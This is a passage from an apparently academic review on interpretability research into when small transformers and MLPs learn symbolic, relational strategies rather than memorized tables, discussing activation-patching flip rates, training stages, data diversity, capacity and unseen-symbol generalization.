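One could test whether the model computes with the map by changing a word's position on it without changing the word's identity. In the grid task, this would mean moving the activation for "apple" to the position of "sand" along the map's two directions and leaving the rest of the activation alone. The model should then predict neighbours of "sand" if it computes with the map, but still predict neighbours of "apple" if the map is a by-product. Moves of the same length in random directions would serve as a control.

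Another test could use pairs of neighbouring words that the walk has not yet visited in succession. Given one word of such a pair, a model that uses a map of the words should give the other a higher probability than equally frequent words farther away. Simple induction would not produce this difference, because the second word has not yet followed the first.

Todd and colleagues' algebra network has both difficulties. Letters from the same group occur together, so mixing alone could cluster them in a plot, even if the network did not use the clusters when answering. A plot could also fail to show a clock that the network uses. On a clock with five positions, any of the four elements other than the identity can serve as the single step without changing the multiplication table. If the network used a different step in each sequence, a probe trained across sequences with fixed labels could fail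 even though every sequence had a perfect clock. Researchers would have to look for circles within each sequence, allowing for every possible step. They could then rotate the vector of one query symbol by one position and check whether the answer also moves by one.

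## Which training conditions produce symbolic strategies

Transformers learned to add angles in one task and to eliminate candidates in another, so the architecture alone does not determine the strategy. To find out what does, Li and Webb trained many networks under different conditions to continue ABA and ABB patterns. Most of the networks were transformers with about 90 million weights. Their circuit marks a role in the example and then seems to rotate the query tokens.

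### The flip rate

The prompt "k d k m p" follows ABA, so its answer is m. Under ABB it would be p. The rule becomes clear at the third token, so Li and Webb averaged the activations at that position over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. The two sets used the same tokens, so the averages should differ only in what depends on the rule. For a new ABA prompt, they then changed the activation at the third token in every layer:

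new activation = old activation − ABA average + ABB average

For ABB prompts they made the opposite change. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires (p in the example). The test prompts used new tokens, so the averages could not already contain the answer.

More varied training data raised the flip rate in four experiments:

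| What varied | Less variety | More variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000 or more: 100% |
| Share of tokens that always have the same role | all: near 0% | none: 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 or more: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |

The first row is the least informative about strategies because networks trained on few prompts memorized them and failed on new ones, so they had no general solution to classify. In the other experiments, even networks with a low flip rate solved new prompts of the kind they had trained on.

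Li and Webb attribute this success to simple statistics about tokens. But in the vocabulary experiment every token was equally likely to have either role, so no single token gave the rule away. The network may instead have memorized which rule each complete example follows. With V tokens there are 2V(V − 1) possible examples, and the training set had 2 million prompts:

| Vocabulary | Possible examples | Average appearances of each in training | Flip rate |
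|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | close to 100% |
| 10,000 | 200 million | 0.01 | close to 100% |

The flip rate rises just where such a table stops being practical. This may also explain the effect of extra rules. The ten rules were patterns of five tokens, and three of them, such as ABCBA, had three different symbols. With 100 tokens, these three patterns alone have 2.9 million possible examples, more than the whole training set. The experiment therefore changed the length of the examples and the number of possible examples along with the number of rules.

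### Reversed roles

Suppose k and m always have role A in training, and d and p always have role B. The network can then learn to take k in third place as a sign of ABA, without comparing it with the other tokens. Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by swapping the two sets of tokens, as in "d k d p m". This is still an ABA prompt, so the answer is p, but a network that takes d in third place as a sign of ABB would answer m.

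With a vocabulary of 100, networks passed this reversed-role test if no token had a fixed role in training, and failed if every token had one. With much larger vocabularies, they passed even when every token had a fixed role. They had plenty of data for learning each token's role, because with 10,000 tokens and 5 million prompts, every token appeared in about 2,000 prompts. But a network has to learn a table of roles token by token, while a comparison works for all tokens once the network has found it.

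Li and Webb measured the fall in flip rate from 98% to near 0% on reversed prompts, so it is not independent of this test. A network confused by such prompts could do badly on both measures. It is also unclear how the 98% fits with the 5% in the vocabulary experiment. Li and Webb's training curves for fixed roles come from networks with a 100-token vocabulary, so the two figures agree only if the 98% came from a larger vocabulary or from later in training.

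### A late change of strategy

The low flip rates for small vocabularies were temporary. Li and Webb measured them when a network first reached 95% accuracy, but when they kept training the networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply. This differs from grokking in modular addition, where a network that had only memorized began to generalize, because these networks already generalized to new prompts before they changed their method.

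A network with two layers and 0.53 million weights skipped the first method. With 50 tokens, its flip rate was already 96% when it reached 95% accuracy, compared with 0% for the large network. Li and Webb conclude that the small network lacked the capacity for a statistical solution. However, it had about 100 weights for each of the 4,900 possible examples, so it might have had room to store them in a table. Another possible reason is speed, since large networks may find the shortcut first. The large network reached 95% accuracy much earlier, but its flip rate took about 6.5 times as long to rise.

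Li and Webb trained without a penalty on large weights, so such a penalty, which researchers often use to explain grokking, cannot explain the late change. They did use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout might favour a rule over a table, but they did not test this.

### Networks without attention

Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seem suited to symbolic computation. One variant had separate MLP weights for each position, and another used a single matrix in place of W_Q, W_K and W_V. Both reached a flip rate of 100%. Replacing the dot product in attention with a small learned network gave a rate of about 90%. A plain MLP, which has no attention and receives all the token embeddings as one long vector, reached 100% in all five runs. It needed about 40,000 training steps to solve the task, compared with about 20,000 for the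 transformer.

Attention is therefore unnecessary for this task. The MLP still used the same embedding table for all positions, so a token contributed the same vector wherever it occurred. This makes it easier to detect that the first and third tokens match. The MLP also had a fixed number of input positions, so the result does not show that it could search a context of 200 facts, as the elimination heads do.

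A second task gave similar results. The network read pairs such as "Alice friendly Bob tall" and had to name the attribute of one person. Li and Webb exchanged the average vectors for the first and second pairs. The flip rate was 100% for both the transformer and the MLP, but 23% for a transformer with a vocabulary of five.

### What the flip rate leaves open

A high flip rate shows that changing one vector can change the rule for many different tokens, and that later computation depends on that vector. This is good evidence for a variable that holds the rule, but it does not show how the network sets that variable. A network could look up the example in a table, write "ABA" into the same direction every time, and still have a high flip rate. The reversed-role test helps to exclude a table of token roles, but not a table of whole examples that includes both orders of every pair.

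A low flip rate is also ambiguous, because a transformer could follow the rule but compare the example's tokens only at the final position. Changing the activation at the third token would then have no effect. For the MLP, which has no separate stream for each position, Li and Webb added the vector to the entire hidden state. The MLP's score is therefore less sensitive to where the network stores the rule, and not strictly comparable with the transformer's.

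Calling the large-vocabulary networks symbolic is justified because they apply the rule to new combinations of tokens, pass the reversed-role test and respond to the exchange of roles. In the MLP, the steps between the input and the role vector remain unknown.

### The order of learning in the algebra network

Todd and colleagues followed the algebra network through training and found the same order of stages in runs with different starting weights and sizes:

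1. The network learns where "=" and the commas belong.
2. It learns closure, so it can name the letters of the query's group. At about the same time it learns to promote the query's own two letters, which solves about half of the identity queries.
3. It learns to copy answers from identical facts, and then from reversed ones.
4. It gradually improves at identity queries and cancellation together.
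5. It begins to solve some associativity queries.

The order in which the network learns these strategies partly follows how much each one helps on the training data. Punctuation makes up two of the five tokens in every fact, and copying solves far more training sequences than the later rules add. But associativity comes last even though it adds slightly more solved sequences than cancellation. Associativity requires the network to combine three facts in the right order, while each fact used in cancellation can lower a logit on its own.

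Todd and colleagues suggest that identity recognition and cancellation improve together because both depend on demotion, which means lowering the logits of wrong letters. The network already promotes plausible letters by the second stage, but it cannot yet demote the identity element for identity recognition or the answers already in use for cancellation.

The main evidence for this hypothesis is the timing. In the trained network, different heads carry out the two kinds of demotion, so none of these heads can be the shared step. That step may lie in an earlier layer that records a fact's symbols at the position of its answer. Copying also needs such a record, which would explain why both skills appear after copying. One could disable candidate heads in the earlier layers and check whether identity recognition and cancellation fail together while closure still works.

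### More groups and wider networks

Todd and colleagues also varied how many groups appear in a sequence. After choosing the first group, their program adds another with probability p_mix, and repeats this until a draw fails or there aren't enough letters. Every sequence therefore has one group when p_mix = 0 and as many as will fit when p_mix = 1. The main network used p_mix = 0.7.

Mixing more groups made the training sequences harder and raised the training loss, yet the networks learned held-out queries sooner and tended to answer them more accurately. Todd and colleagues point to the greater variety within each sequence and to the smaller role of copying. For example, if all 50 facts in a context come from C₄, the chance that a particular product is missing is (15/16)⁵⁰, or 4%. If four separate copies of C₄ share the context equally, the chance is about 45%, which gives the network far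 more opportunities to learn something besides copying. Training on single groups without ever repeating a fact could separate the two effects.

The network also has to be wide enough. These are the best results within 60,000 training steps:

| Width | Verbatim copying | Commutative copying | Identity | Held-out queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 9% | 17% | 63% | 13% |
| 256 | 100% | 88% | 86% | 61% |
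| 512 | 100% | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The narrow networks resemble wider ones that stopped partway through training. At width 128, the network solved more than half of the identity queries but could not copy, which fits the second stage. At width 256, it copied perfectly but was weak on held-out queries. The table does not show whether more training would have improved these networks. Networks with fewer layers or heads also learned more slowly, though one with two layers answered 93.5% of held-out queries.

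### Memorizing and generalizing as competitors

More varied training data can change which circuit a network forms, as well as how well it performs. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. A *Markov chain* moves at random among a set of states, here ten, and the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Before training, they generated K chains at random and drew every training sequence from one of them.

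The network can predict the next state by counting. If d followed k in six of ten earlier cases, it gives d a probability of about 60%. Or it can identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use the probabilities it stored for that chain. Either method can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, so there are four strategies. Gibson and colleagues found all four, at different values of K and different times in training.

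Counting pairs passes the renaming test because it works on any chain, but recognizing a stored chain fails because renaming the states usually produces a chain the network has never seen. The two methods also use different circuits. An induction head counts the pairs. To recognize a chain, the network averages information about neighbouring pairs over the whole sequence into one vector, which a later MLP layer uses to retrieve the probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues patched this vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the network predicted according to the first chain.

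The outcome depended on the number of chains:

| Number of chains | What the network learns after simple frequencies |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | It memorizes the chains and never forms the induction head. |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It counts pairs first, then gradually memorizes the chains. |
| More than about 7,000 | It continues to count pairs. |

Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to speed. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives more of the later training signal, which hinders the other's learning. To test this, they slowed only the learning of the induction head, which roughly doubled the threshold. Neither capacity nor diversity can explain this effect, because the architecture and data stayed the same. When they instead made memorizing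 easier by giving the network each chain's identity, the threshold rose about tenfold. Chance also matters near the threshold. With 94 chains and only the starting weights varied, some networks formed the induction head early and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

The figure of 7,000 for the upper threshold is an extrapolation from how the delay before memorizing grows with K, and a second method gave about 5,000. The threshold seems to come from capacity. In a simplified model of the memorizing circuit, it grew roughly exponentially with the length of the vector that identifies the chain. Removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities lowered the threshold tenfold.

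### Symbols that never appeared in training

A rule over variables should also work for symbols that are new to the network. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* proved in 2023 that transformers can achieve this when they only have to label templates such as αα and αβ. With high probability, the error is at most

C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant and δ is the allowed chance of failure, apart from a second term that vanishes quickly as n grows. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the highest probability that any one symbol fills a slot in a template. With 100 equally common symbols and two slots, ρ is 50. More examples reduce only the first term, so a large training set with few symbols is not enough. The proof covers a very wide one-layer transformer in which training changes only the last layer.

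The same paper proves that ordinary MLPs fail on unseen symbols however much data they receive. This does not contradict Li and Webb's result, because their test prompts apparently contained new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, show another way around the proof. In their same-or-different task each symbol is a fixed random vector, so a new symbol uses the same input units as the old ones. An MLP with four neurons can solve the task. If S is the sum of the first vector's components and T that of the second's, it computes

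|S + T| − r|S − T|.

For two identical symbols, the second term disappears and the score is positive. For two different symbols, a large r usually makes the score negative (94% of the time when r = 10). Tong and Pehlevan found that training leads to this kind of solution when it strongly changes the network's internal features, and a few training symbols are then enough. When the features stay close to their random starting values, the number of symbols needed can grow with the square of the vectors' length. The architecture and task were the same in both cases.

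In *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, Guan and Bradic (2026) refine the diversity condition for classification. They assume that no string fits two templates, that only the last layer learns, and that the similarity the fixed layers compute between two strings does not depend on the symbols' names. They then split the classifier's score into the score it would give if training examples never shared a symbol by accident and the change caused by these accidental overlaps. For example, if the first part favours the right label by 2 for a given template and the overlaps can shift the score by at most 0.5, the classifier labels every new string of that template correctly.

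A larger vocabulary makes overlaps rarer. Two random examples with two symbols each have a 38% chance of sharing at least one symbol when the vocabulary has 10 symbols, 4% when it has 100 and 0.8% when it has 500. Guan and Bradic show that the arrangement of the overlaps also matters. Overlaps concentrated on a few examples can do more harm than the same number spread evenly, and overlaps with opposite effects can cancel. Fixed words in a template, such as "print", overlap at any vocabulary size. Since the theory keeps the internal layers fixed, it can explain when a comparison carries over to new symbols, but not how heads for abstraction or elimination form.

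Producing an unseen symbol as the answer is harder than classifying it. The 2023 paper proved that transformers with large embeddings fail even to copy one, and that a single extra parameter per head removes this failure. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, found that this remedy is not enough when a problem contains several unseen symbols, because their output vectors become nearly identical in training. An unseen symbol is never the right answer, so training lowers the scores of all such symbols in much the same way. A penalty on large weights then shrinks the remaining differences. Lazić and colleagues prove that each step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies the distance between two of these vectors by at most

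1 − ηλ + ηr²p,

where η is the step size, λ the strength of the penalty, r the maximum length of the final activation and p the highest probability that the network gives either symbol. Once p is close to zero, the distance shrinks steadily. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, less than 1% of it would remain after 50,000 steps.

In experiments on logic problems, the vectors also became similar under AdamW, a more common training method, even without the penalty. A network may therefore have learned the right rule and still fail on new symbols because it cannot tell them apart. Networks reasoned reliably with unseen symbols when Lazić and colleagues combined a direct route for copying input embeddings, many different symbols in training, and embeddings that stayed frozen or were periodically reset. The algebra network avoids the problem because all 16 letters appear throughout its training.

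### How the explanations fit together

Removing fixed meanings, the most obvious difference between the algebra task and modular addition, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a relational strategy. The Sudoku network learned elimination with fixed tokens, and Li and Webb's networks with large vocabularies learned to compare tokens even when every token had a fixed role. In their smallest vocabularies, no token had a fixed role, yet the flip rate was at first 0%. Assigning letters at random rules out only solutions that store a permanent value for each letter.

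Data diversity has broader experimental support. It seems to work by increasing the number of entries that a shortcut would have to store, so that number is the useful one to count. It can be small even in a large dataset, as with the 4,900 examples in 2 million prompts. Diversity favours general solutions over tables, but it does not determine whether those solutions are symbolic. For example, networks trained on modular addition learn a clock algorithm that represents numbers as points on a circle, and networks that memorize graphs can arrange the nodes geometrically.

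The algebra network needs enough width to learn its rules, but extra capacity gave Li and Webb's large network an early shortcut. Learning speed matters in both cases because a network tends to adopt the first method that substantially reduces its errors. Whether it later switches depends on how much further the other method would reduce those errors and whether the network has enough capacity to learn it.

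The algebra task could test this account. Todd and colleagues assigned new letters to the groups in every sequence, but one could instead train networks on a fixed set of K assignments and vary K, as Gibson and colleagues did with their chains. A network trained on few assignments should learn to recognize each one and retrieve stored products, and it should fail when the letters change. As K grows, networks should switch to copying and elimination. If speed determines where this switch happens, slowing the formation of the copying and elimination heads should move it to a larger K.
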